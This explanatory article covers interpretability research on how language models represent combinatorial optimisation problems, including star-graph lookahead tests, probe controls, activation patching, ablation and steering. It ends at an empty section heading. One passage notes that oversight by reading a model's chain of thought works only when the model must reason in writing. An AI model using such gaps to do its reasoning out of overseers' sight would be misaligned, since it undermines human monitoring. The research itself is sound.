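# Internal representations of language models on combinatorial optimisation tasks

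## Combinatorial problems, hidden states and what solving internally means

Solving a combinatorial problem means finding the best option, or any valid one, in a finite but usually enormous set. Examples include planning delivery rounds, scheduling jobs on factory machines and timetabling university exams. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take such a problem as plain text and return an answer. Researchers have begun to study the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, to find out how much of the solving happens there.

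### Four problems

The travelling salesman problem gives a list of cities and the distances between them, and asks for the shortest round trip that visits each city once. For example, towns A and B lie 1 km apart on opposite sides of a straight east–west road, with C on the road 5 km to the west and D 5 km to the east. Two of the three possible round trips go directly between A and B, but they are each 21.05 km long because they also include the 10 km between C and D. The third, A–C–B–D–A, is only 20.10 km long. The number of round trips through *n* cities is (*n* − 1)!/2, which is about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty cities.

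In job-shop scheduling, each job is a chain of operations in a fixed order, each operation needs a particular machine, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Suppose one job needs three hours on a cutter and then two on a drill, while another needs one hour on the cutter and then four on the drill. All the work is finished at hour 9 if the long cut goes first, but at hour 7 if the short cut does. No schedule can finish before hour 7, because the drill has six hours of work and can't start until hour 1.

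A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. Graph colouring is the task of giving every node a colour so that no edge connects two nodes of the same colour, using as few colours as possible. In an exam timetable, the nodes are exams, the colours are time slots, and an edge between two exams means that some student takes both.

Path-finding asks for a route along the edges of a graph from a start node to a goal node, often the shortest one.

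The four towns with their distances are one *instance* of the travelling salesman problem. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as kilometres, finishing time or number of colours. An *exact algorithm* always returns the best answer. A *heuristic* is a quick rule that often gives a good answer but guarantees nothing. The standard example is to go to the nearest unvisited city each time. On cities scattered at random over a plane, this rule gives tours that are on average about 25% longer than the shortest. On the four towns it misses the shortest tour from every starting point, because it always takes the short road between A and B and then has to use the 10 km road.

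A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Travelling salesman, job-shop scheduling and graph colouring are all NP-hard, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them or proved that none exists. Path-finding is easier, because a search that spreads outwards from the start, one edge at a time, finds the shortest route quickly even on large graphs. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of setting on/off switches to meet a long list of conditions, but these do not change this division. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains, a better running time in theory does not by itself make large instances quick to solve or amount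 to a fast method in the sense above.

An example from the same article shows the difference between finding a very good tour and knowing that it is the best. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. It was the shortest possible, but nobody knew that until May 2004, after a computation that took about 85 years of processor time had ruled out every shorter one. To test whether a model represents the best tour internally, a researcher first needs that tour from an exact algorithm, which is easier to get for small instances.

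### From text to hidden states

Most language models are transformers, which process a whole text through a stack of similar layers. The prompt for the four towns might be "A (0, 0.5), B (0, −0.5), C (−5, 0), D (5, 0). Give the shortest round trip." The model's software first splits this into tokens, which are short fragments such as a letter, a bracket or part of a number. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector.

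Each layer updates every vector in two moves. The first move, attention, lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes one weight per available token,

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where *q* is a vector computed from the token doing the looking, *K* collects vectors computed from the tokens it may look at, *d* is the length of those vectors, and softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives a mixture of the others' contents in those proportions. In the second move a small network transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer, also called an activation. For a sense of scale, the small transformer that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained for path-finding has 8 layers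 and hidden states of 128 numbers. Large models have many more layers and far longer vectors.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Each run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and yields one token. To write more, the model appends that token to the text and runs again.

The text gives the coordinates of the four towns but not the distances between them. The model would have to compute each distance from a pair of coordinates, such as those of A and C, add four distances to get the length of one round trip, and compare three lengths to pick the shortest. It can do some of this work in parallel within a layer, but it cannot add distances before computing them, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit in one forward pass. A *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model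 writes out before its answer, loosens that limit because each written step becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

### Strong answers and what they leave open

The best systems of 2026 produce very good solutions to combinatorial problems. In July an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming competition in Tokyo. In the heuristics division, entrants try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended optimisation task. The previous year's winner guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the division for exact algorithms, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's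 *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

In an earlier win, the search more clearly took place outside the language models. In December 2025 ALE-Agent, a system by the Japanese start-up Sakana AI that runs on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, came first in an AtCoder heuristic contest ahead of 804 people. The task was to plan production in a factory whose machines build other machines. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) describes the winning method, which combined a rule that valued machines not yet running as if they already were with local search moves that could rearrange large parts of a plan. ALE-Agent wrote this method as a program, and an ordinary processor then did the searching. Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026)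 describes how the system that beat the top human score on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics also worked over many rounds, generating, evaluating and refining one candidate solution after another.

A high score in such a contest is therefore weak evidence of what a forward pass can do by itself. Xu and colleagues found that models solved far deeper path-finding tasks when they could write out their steps. The difference matters to people who oversee models by reading their chains of thought, because this works only to the extent that a model has to reason in writing.

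A poor answer is also an unreliable guide to what a model represents internally. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) asked models directly for properties of a problem instance and looked for the same properties in the models' hidden states (*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*). The models often failed to state a value that their hidden states partly reflected.

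### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a model "represents" or "solves" a routing problem internally can mean three different things, each needing more evidence than the last. The rival explanation for each is *pattern matching*, in which the result depends only on a surface regularity that happens to correlate with the right answer in the instances tested. Pattern matching would look different for each claim.

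The weakest claim is that **the hidden states describe the instance**, for example by reflecting how many towns it has or how widely they are spread. Researchers check this with a *probe*, a small predictor trained to recover a chosen property from hidden states, and call the property *decodable* if the probe succeeds. A probe can succeed through pattern matching on text length alone. A list of fifty towns takes more tokens than a list of ten, so a probe can predict the number of towns from any vector that reflects prompt length, even if the hidden states don't represent the towns themselves.

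A stronger claim is that **the hidden states hold quantities that the model had to compute**, such as whether the link from A to C lies on the best tour, or the earliest hour a schedule can end. The distinction from describing the input is not sharp, since even an average distance takes arithmetic, but the clear cases are those where the answer depends on the whole instance at once. Pattern matching is harder to detect here because simple clues work well. Short links usually belong to the best tour, so a probe can predict which links are on the tour much better than chance even if the hidden states hold only the length of each link. Instances like the four towns expose this because the best tour leaves out the shortest link. A convincing test therefore includes many instances where the simple clue gives the wrong answer.

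A quantity that the model has computed may be present in the hidden states without affecting the output. The strongest claim is that **the model runs a procedure on these quantities, that the procedure works on new kinds of instance, and that its result determines the answer**. Evidence for this claim must show both that the model succeeds on problem sizes or shapes not seen in training, and that swapping in the hidden state from another instance changes the answer to match. At this level, pattern matching means stored answers or a rule that holds only for the kinds of instance used in training. Xu and colleagues saw the clearest example in a small transformer that did not learn a working strategy. It fit its training graphs better and better but did no better than guessing on new ones.

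A model that uses a heuristic is running a procedure, not just matching patterns. A model that went to the nearest unvisited town at each step, entirely inside its hidden states, would have to keep track of where it had been and compare distances again each time. This procedure would carry over to new maps, but it would get the four-town example wrong. A model can therefore run a procedure without always finding the best answer, and for large instances of NP-hard problems, it is realistic to expect a procedure that finds good answers but sometimes misses the best one.

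### A task without clues: the star graph

Tours and schedules contain many useful clues, so several groups test internal search on a graph built to have none. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposed this graph as a minimal test of planning. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central start node, and the goal is the end of one branch. In Xu and colleagues' version, the model has to name only the first node on the path to the goal.

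With three branches of three nodes each, the graph has ten nodes and nine edges. Here is one instance, with node 7 in the centre:

| First node | Second node | End node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |

Xu and colleagues number the nodes at random and shuffle the edges, so the model receives the graph without this tidy layout. Its input amounts to the edge list 1–8, 7–3, 2–9, 10–6, 7–5, 9–4, 7–2, 5–1, 3–10, with start 7 and goal 8. The right answer is 5.

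The candidates for the first step are 2, 5 and 3. Each appears in exactly two edges, one to the centre and one outwards, and their branches are equally long. Their numbers and their places in the list are arbitrary. The next nodes out, 9, 1 and 10, don't distinguish the branches either, because each also has two edges and none is the goal. The only relevant difference is that one branch ends in 8, the goal.

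If the three outermost edges (9–4, 1–8 and 10–6) are hidden, node 8 could belong to any branch, and the best possible guess is right one time in three. If the three middle edges are hidden instead, 8 is connected to 1, but 1 could belong to 2, 5 or 3, so the chance is again one in three. A model that does reliably better than that on the full graph must have combined edges along the whole path from the goal to the first node. *Lookahead* is the number of steps a solver must search ahead before it can choose the next step correctly. Xu and colleagues count three for this graph, one for each edge between the goal and the centre.

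If branches had only two nodes, the answer would be whichever node shares an edge with the goal, and a model could find it with a single lookup. Xu and colleagues exclude such graphs for this reason, noting that simple attention patterns that copy a token's earlier neighbour can solve them.

A solver can get to 5 in three ways. It can start at the centre and follow all three branches outwards in parallel, checking at each step whether one has reached 8. It can follow one branch to its end and then try the next, which takes up to nine steps here. Or it can work backwards from 8. Node 8 appears in only one edge, 1–8; node 1 also appears in 5–1; and node 5 also appears in 7–5, which connects to the centre. Working backwards takes three lookups and no wrong turns, because every node has only one way back. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls this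 the much simpler solution. The task is therefore computationally easy, and NP-hardness cannot explain a model's failure on it.

The task also deliberately asks for only the first node after the centre. If the model had to write the whole path 7, 5, 1, 8, the usual way of training would show it the correct earlier nodes while it learned to predict the next one. Once it had seen 5, it could produce 1 by following the edge that leads on from 5, and it could copy the goal, 8, from the question. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. On the graph above, a model that used this trick and had no lookahead would always get the last two nodes right and would get the first node after the centre right a third of the time. It would therefore get 78% of the nodes correct while picking the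 right branch only at chance.

Success on star graphs is thus good evidence of lookahead, though it does not show which method the model used or whether that method would work on longer branches. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Xu and colleagues point out, real tasks contain local clues that may let a model get by with less search. A model that fails on a star graph may therefore still plan a decent delivery route. The same clues weaken the evidence from tours, schedules and colourings, where a model can score above chance by using short links and other partly reliable hints, without searching.

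## How a probe works and what its score can show

A probe is simple to train, but its score is easy to misread. A high score can come from something the model worked out, a quirk of the benchmark, or arithmetic the probe does itself.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states reflect the density of a graph, which is the share of possible edges that are present. The researcher collects a few hundred graphs, computes each density with an ordinary program and writes each graph out as text. A model whose weights stay fixed then reads every text, and the researcher saves the hidden state of every token at one layer.

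A graph with 1,902 edges takes thousands of tokens, but the probe needs one vector per graph. Reducing the many vectors to one is called *pooling*. If the text has *T* tokens with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*_T, the common choices are the mean, the maximum of each entry *j* across tokens, and the last token's state:

$$h^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,\qquad h^{\text{max}}_j=\max_t h_{t,j},\qquad h^{\text{last}}=h_T.$$

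The choice between mean pooling and the last token's hidden state affects what a good score means. In a packing problem, for example, each item's token might have a hidden state that reflects only that item's weight. Mean pooling would then give the probe the average weight, even though the model never computed it. The last token's state avoids this problem because any information it holds about earlier tokens got there through the model's attention.

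For a numerical property such as density, a common probe is ridge regression. It predicts the value *y*ᵢ of instance *i* as a weighted sum of the pooled state *h*ᵢ, and picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-w^{\top}h_i-b\right)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights, more strongly as α grows. Without this penalty, a probe could fit any labels, even random ones, because a hidden state may have thousands of entries while a study has a few hundred instances. Da Ros and colleagues also compress each state to at most 128 numbers before fitting their ridge probe.

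For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a link belongs to the best tour, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h_i+b)}},$$

and picks the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

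The researcher then scores the probe on instances that were not used to train it. For numerical properties, the usual score is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. For yes-or-no properties, the score is often the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

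Both probes are linear. A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network or a set of decision trees. If it does no better than the linear probe, the hidden states already encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover. If it does much better, either the hidden states encode the property non-linearly, or they encode only the information needed to compute it and the probe did the computation.

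*Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of the second case, in networks built only for routing problems. These networks start from vectors that are a linear transformation of each city's coordinates. A linear probe on these vectors could not predict the distance between two cities (*R*² of about 0), but a probe that could multiply its inputs together reached an *R*² of 0.71 for one of the networks. No attention layer had run yet, so the probe itself did the multiplications needed to predict the distance.

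### A density probe that never counts an edge

A graph with 100 nodes can have at most 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 edges, so one with 1,902 edges has a density of 2 × 1,902 / (100 × 99) = 0.384. Now imagine a benchmark that contains hundreds of different graphs but only three combinations of size and density:

| Nodes | Edges | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 715 | 0.584 |
| 100 | 1,902 | 0.384 |
| 150 | 2,056 | 0.184 |

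A linear probe can predict the density of every graph in this benchmark almost perfectly as 0.784 − 0.004 × (number of nodes). It needs only the node count, so it can score well even if the model has not represented any edges. Testing on unseen graphs from the same benchmark does not rule this out, since they follow the same pattern.

A test set with fixed graph size and varying density exposes the shortcut. For example, four graphs with 100 nodes each and 990, 1,902, 2,970 and 3,960 edges have densities of 0.2, 0.384, 0.6 and 0.8. The probe predicts 0.384 for all four, so its *R*² on this set is about −0.25.

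A probe that relied on prompt length could still do well on these four graphs, because more edges mean more text. The researcher therefore also needs graphs with the same number of edges but different numbers of nodes. With 1,902 edges, a graph of 80 nodes has a density of 0.602 and a graph of 150 nodes 0.170, although their prompts are about equally long. To get both test sets right, a probe needs access to both the node count and the edge count.

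A probe may recover a graph's edge count even if the model never counted the edges. Da Ros and colleagues give the example of a graph with 100 nodes and 1,902 edges, and its standard file format begins with a line containing both numbers. To test whether a model counts edges, the researcher has to delete that line.

### Controls

These test sets depend on the researcher having guessed the shortcut, but other controls need a less specific guess. The simplest is to train a predictor on information available without the model, such as the node count, the number of tokens or the words of the prompt, and to count only the probe's improvement over that predictor.

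A probe's lead over a predictor that uses only the model's written output can be small. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could tell if two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had solved hard mathematics problems correctly. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A predictor that used eleven features of the written solution, such as how often it contained verifying or backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided beforehand not to count a lead below 0.05, so neither lead counted. The baseline also has to be strong. A plain logistic regression on the same eleven features scored lower, so using it as the baseline would have exaggerated the probe's advantage.

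An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, gives another baseline. Its hidden states still depend on the input, so a probe can decode information from them. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from such random networks. Only what a probe decodes beyond this baseline can be credited to the model's training.

Neither baseline shows how much the probe could have memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the *control task* to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the grammatical class of each word, which was one of 45. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random class that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which class. They defined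 *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real classes | Random classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy reveals less about ELMo. With 10 hidden units instead of the default 1,000, it still reached 97.2% accuracy, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

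The control that gives each word a random label does not carry over directly to whole instances, because words recur and instances usually do not. Belinkov raises the same problem for properties of whole sentences. One solution is to shuffle the real labels among cases that share the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that separate "recovering" from "failed" hidden states, where the suspected shortcut is the state's position in the text. It shuffles labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual questions. The real probes beat their shuffled versions by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is evidence that they did not rely on position alone.

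For the density probe, the equivalent control is to shuffle densities among graphs with the same number of nodes. In the invented benchmark, those graphs all have the same density, so shuffling would change nothing, the control probe would do exactly as well as the real one, and selectivity would be zero. Zero selectivity would not prove that the hidden states lack the density. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity means researchers cannot tell what the probe relied on.

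Optimisation problems allow one more control, which is to test only on cases that a simple heuristic gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues built such a test for their routing networks from cases where the nearest city is the wrong next stop.

### Scores that controls changed

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each benchmark had its own vocabulary and layout, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%, so the first probe may have been detecting the benchmark rather than the type of reasoning.

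The researchers then predicted each hidden state from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The probe's fall to chance does not show that the model handles all three reasoning types alike. Each type came from its own benchmark, so subtracting everything linked to the benchmark would also have removed any trace of the reasoning type, making a fall to chance close to guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove real signal, and they did not test the milder version that subtracts only the number of options and the length. The experiment does show that the original 100% score was not evidence of separate reasoning types. A study that trained a probe to distinguish routing problems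 from scheduling problems would have the same flaw if it took each kind from a different collection.

When a probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly, another possible explanation is that it only recognises hard questions, which models fail more often. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using synthetic logic questions and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, only in cases where the text had not yet stated an answer. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, while predictions based on the model's confidence in its own tokens scored 0.515.

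On 1,164 new questions, Kirin added facts about the question to the baseline, including the length of the proof it required. The baseline then scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Much of what had looked like foresight across questions could also be predicted from the question.

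Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success. Kirin paired a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The probe may still have picked up nothing beyond the text, because a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe also did better on pairs where the wrong answer would be stated earlier than the right one (76%, against 52% in the other pairs), which suggests that it partly detected a model rushing to a conclusion.

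For a routing problem, the within-question test would compare a good and a bad tour that the model produced for the same map. The researcher also has to keep all answers to the same question together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results partly because it put answers to the same question in both sets.

### Does the model do the computing, or the probe?

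Researchers disagree about what it shows when a probe can decode a property, even when every control is in place. The argument for probes is that hidden states are hard to interpret and a model's score on its main task is a single coarse number, whereas probes can describe a layer through many simple properties. Belinkov concludes that probing cannot support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but with good controls can support relative ones, such as how easy a property is to extract. Probing can also show which information is available for some other use, whether or not the model itself uses it.

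The objection is that a good enough probe can find almost anything. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this in mathematical form. Let *S* be the input text, *R* the hidden states computed from it and *Y* the property of interest. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about *Y* but cannot create it, so

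$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;S).$$

If different texts always produce different hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the property as the text does.

In the travelling salesman problem, the coordinates of the cities determine the length of the shortest tour. The prompt and any hidden states that preserve the coordinates therefore contain enough information to work out that length, even if the model has not computed it. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the length by solving the problem itself.

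Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that learns a task and one that finds information about it. They recommend using the most accurate probe, and they object to selectivity because it penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language. In their experiments, BERT, another early language model, gave more information about grammatical class than simple word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. But they accept that probing may be about *ease of extraction*, which they thought nobody had yet defined properly.

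For combinatorial problems, it is more useful to ask how easily a property can be extracted, which is a reason to use weak probes. A weighted sum cannot compare billions of tours, so if it can identify the links of the best tour on maps where short links are misleading, most of the computation happened before the probe. Belinkov describes a graded measure of ease of extraction, developed by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, which counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Properties that are easier to extract need fewer bits.

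Other work suggests that the worry about powerful probes does not apply in every case. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built linear probes without fitting them to labels. They modelled each hidden state as a combination of items and positions, such as "the number 7 in third place", and derived the probe's weights from that model. These probes performed about as well as trained ones, so their success did not depend on learning the task from labelled examples. The tests covered short number sequences and simple sentences, where the probed property was part of the input and required no computation.

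Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the hidden states come from a network with random weights.

The choice of probe can reverse a finding. Subhnil and colleagues compared solutions that one bad step had made unrecoverable with wrong solutions that another attempt would probably have fixed. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final correctness gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score 76% of the time. A probe with a different design and different training labels, but reading the same layers, did so 40% of the time. Neither ordering can therefore be taken as the one that the hidden states represent.

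A probe's score does not show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property from models that did not need it for their task. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and see what happens to the output.

### Changing the hidden states

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. In the earlier star graph, the goal is node 8 and the right first step is 5, but if the goal were node 4, the right first step would be 2. A researcher runs the model on both versions, copies the hidden state of one token at one layer from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the answer changes from 5 to 2, the copied state was enough to determine the answer.

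What that result means depends on where the state was copied. In an early layer, the goal token's state is little more than the word "4", so patching it amounts to editing the question. In a late layer, the last token's state may already hold the finished answer, in which case patching it reveals nothing about how the model found it. Patches in between are the most informative, especially if the researcher predicts the new answer in advance. Patching only part of a state carries a further risk. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showing that such a patch can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

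*Ablation* removes something from the hidden state. The common version takes the direction ŵ that a probe found, scaled to length one, and deletes it:

$$h'=h-(h^{\top}\hat w)\,\hat w .$$

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete the part of its hidden state that a probe reads. If the model then fails, they often conclude that it needed the property, and if nothing changes, that it did not. Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the property in place. Suppose a hidden state stores the same bit twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe recovers the bit perfectly. Whether the model fails depends only on which copy it uses.

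Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on simple sequence tasks, such as tracking whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s so far. In one case, a probe scored 0.987 before the ablation and a new probe scored 0.988 after it. The remedy is to fit probes and delete their directions repeatedly until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and one other, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, whereas random deletions removed at most 3.9%.

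This stronger test also has limits. On a bracket-matching task, the procedure deleted 100 of the layer's 128 directions, but deleting 100 random directions was also very damaging. In larger pretrained models, the deletion was often incomplete. In one run on the odd-or-even task, the network solved the task as well as before even though no linear probe could still recover the property, so the property may have survived in a non-linear form.

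*Steering* adds a direction instead of removing one. A common recipe takes the average hidden state in each of two groups of examples, μ_A and μ_B, and pushes the model from A towards B:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat v,\qquad \hat v=\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\lVert\mu_B-\mu_A\rVert},$$

where α sets the strength of the push. Steering can show that a direction controls behaviour, but any strong push disturbs a model. The result therefore needs a comparison with random directions of the same strength.

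Sahoo and colleagues made that comparison on at most 15 questions that Qwen3-14B had previously answered wrongly. Steering towards another reasoning type corrected 40.0% of the answers, and random directions corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a *p*-value of 6/21, or 0.286. With so few questions, the test could have detected only a large effect.

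A direction can also predict well without being useful for controlling the model. Kirin's probe could help decide when to withhold an answer, but steering the model along directions taken from probes did not improve its answers.

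## Pretrained models on packing, colouring, scheduling and knapsack instances

Da Ros and colleagues studied pretrained language models with no special training for optimisation, and ran three tests on the same instances. They asked a model for a property of an instance, tried to decode that property from the model's hidden states, and used the hidden states to predict which of several solvers would do best on the instance. Their earlier conference paper, *Probing LLMs on Optimization Problems* (2025), included only the first test.

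### Instances, formats and features

Their four problems are graph colouring, job-shop scheduling and two packing problems, bin packing and knapsack. In bin packing, items of given weights must go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a profit, and the aim is to choose the most profitable set of items within a weight limit.

The sample contains 440 bin-packing, 413 graph-colouring, 223 job-shop and 265 knapsack instances, about 5% of four public collections. Each instance comes in three text formats. The *standard* format is the bare file that optimisation researchers exchange. One bin-packing file begins 1000, 1000, 700, 700, which gives the number of items, the capacity and the first two weights, without labels. The *natural-language* format puts the same numbers into sentences. The *code-like* format assigns them to named variables,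 in the style of MiniZinc, a language for describing problems to solvers.

All five models are open-weight. Three are Meta's Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion.

An *instance feature* is a measurable property of an instance. The researchers chose 31 and sorted them by how much computation a model should need to find them. Seven are stated in the text, such as bin capacity. Twelve need a short calculation, such as finding the largest weight, and twelve need a longer one, such as taking an average.

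Some features are easier than this sorting suggests. The bin-packing files list the weights in descending order, so the largest weight is the first one. Seven of the graph-colouring features count as hard, but four of them (the density, the nodes per edge, the edges per node and the average number of edges at each node) can be calculated from the numbers of nodes and edges, which the file states. For example, a graph with 100 nodes and 1,902 edges has 0.053 nodes per edge, 19.02 edges per node and an average of 38.04 edges at each node. Only the other three hard features (the highest, the lowest and the first node's number of edges) require a model to read the edge list.

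### Asking for a feature and decoding it

The researchers gave the model an instance and a description of a feature, and asked for the feature's value as a single number, or "null" if the model could not determine it. Software restricted the reply to that format, which prevented malformed answers but not wrong ones.

To decode a feature, they gave the model only the instance, with no question. They pooled the final layer's hidden states into one vector by taking the mean, the maximum or the last token's state. For each feature, they then trained a linear probe, a small neural network and boosted trees, which are a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.

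The models accurately reported the features that they could copy from the input. In the natural-language format, all five models had an average error of zero on every such feature of all four problems. The standard format was much harder because nothing in the file or the prompt explained what each number meant. Llama 70B had an average error of about 318,000 on the knapsack capacity in that format and zero in the other two.

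The smaller models did badly on computed features. The first version of the study ran one family of models on all 26,860 instances in the collections, and at most 14% of answers on the hardest group of features were exactly right for any problem and format. The revised version compares asking all five models for the features directly with probing their internal states. The table gives the average absolute error on the hardest features in the natural-language format, with the linear probe applied to mean-pooled states.

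| Model | Bin packing: asked | Probe | Colouring: asked | Probe | Knapsack: asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 115.00 | 1.55 | 220.02 | 1.79 | 240.48 | 5.87 |
| Llama 8B | 36.54 | 2.13 | 43.10 | 1.86 | 251.33 | 5.91 |
| Llama 70B | 23.10 | 3.37 | 13.06 | 1.83 | 43.24 | 5.97 |
| gpt-oss 20B | no figure | 4.44 | 0.005 | 1.67 | 0.86 | 6.07 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 4.39 | 4.02 | 0.09 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 5.90 |

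Probing the Llama models was more accurate than asking them, particularly on the harder features, and often by a factor of ten or more. With gpt-oss, however, the model's answers on colouring and knapsack were much closer to the truth than the probe's predictions, so the results do not support Da Ros and colleagues' description of probing as consistently more accurate.

The gpt-oss models often replied "null" on the hardest features, in some settings almost always, and their average error covers only the answers they gave. Their near-zero error on colouring may come mostly from the four features that can be computed from just the numbers of nodes and edges.

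The probe's error barely changes across models on colouring and knapsack, and on bin packing it is larger for the bigger models. If the probe were detecting a calculation the model had done, we would expect its error to be lower for models that calculate better.

Mean pooling is a simpler explanation for some of the probe's success. It can produce averages over items by itself, and all three of the hardest knapsack features are such averages, as is the only one for bin packing. In the first version of the study, the linear probe's error on the hardest knapsack features was about two to five times as large with the last token's state as with mean pooling, depending on the format. Pooling does not explain the whole gap between probing and asking the model, though, because the last-token error was still only 18 to 34, compared with 259 to 382 from asking.

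In the appendix results for job-shop scheduling, the linear probe and the boosted trees both predicted the average duration with an error of 0.000 on unseen instances, for every model and format. These results are hard to take at face value, because boosted trees build their predictions from averages of the training values and could hardly be that exact unless the average duration was nearly the same in every instance.

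The neural-network probe missed the knapsack capacity by between 315,600 and 317,500 for all fifteen combinations of model and format. It seems to have learned almost nothing about capacity from the hidden states, probably because the numbers were so large. Its poor scores therefore can't show whether the models encode the features non-linearly.

### Model size, written reasoning and blank answers

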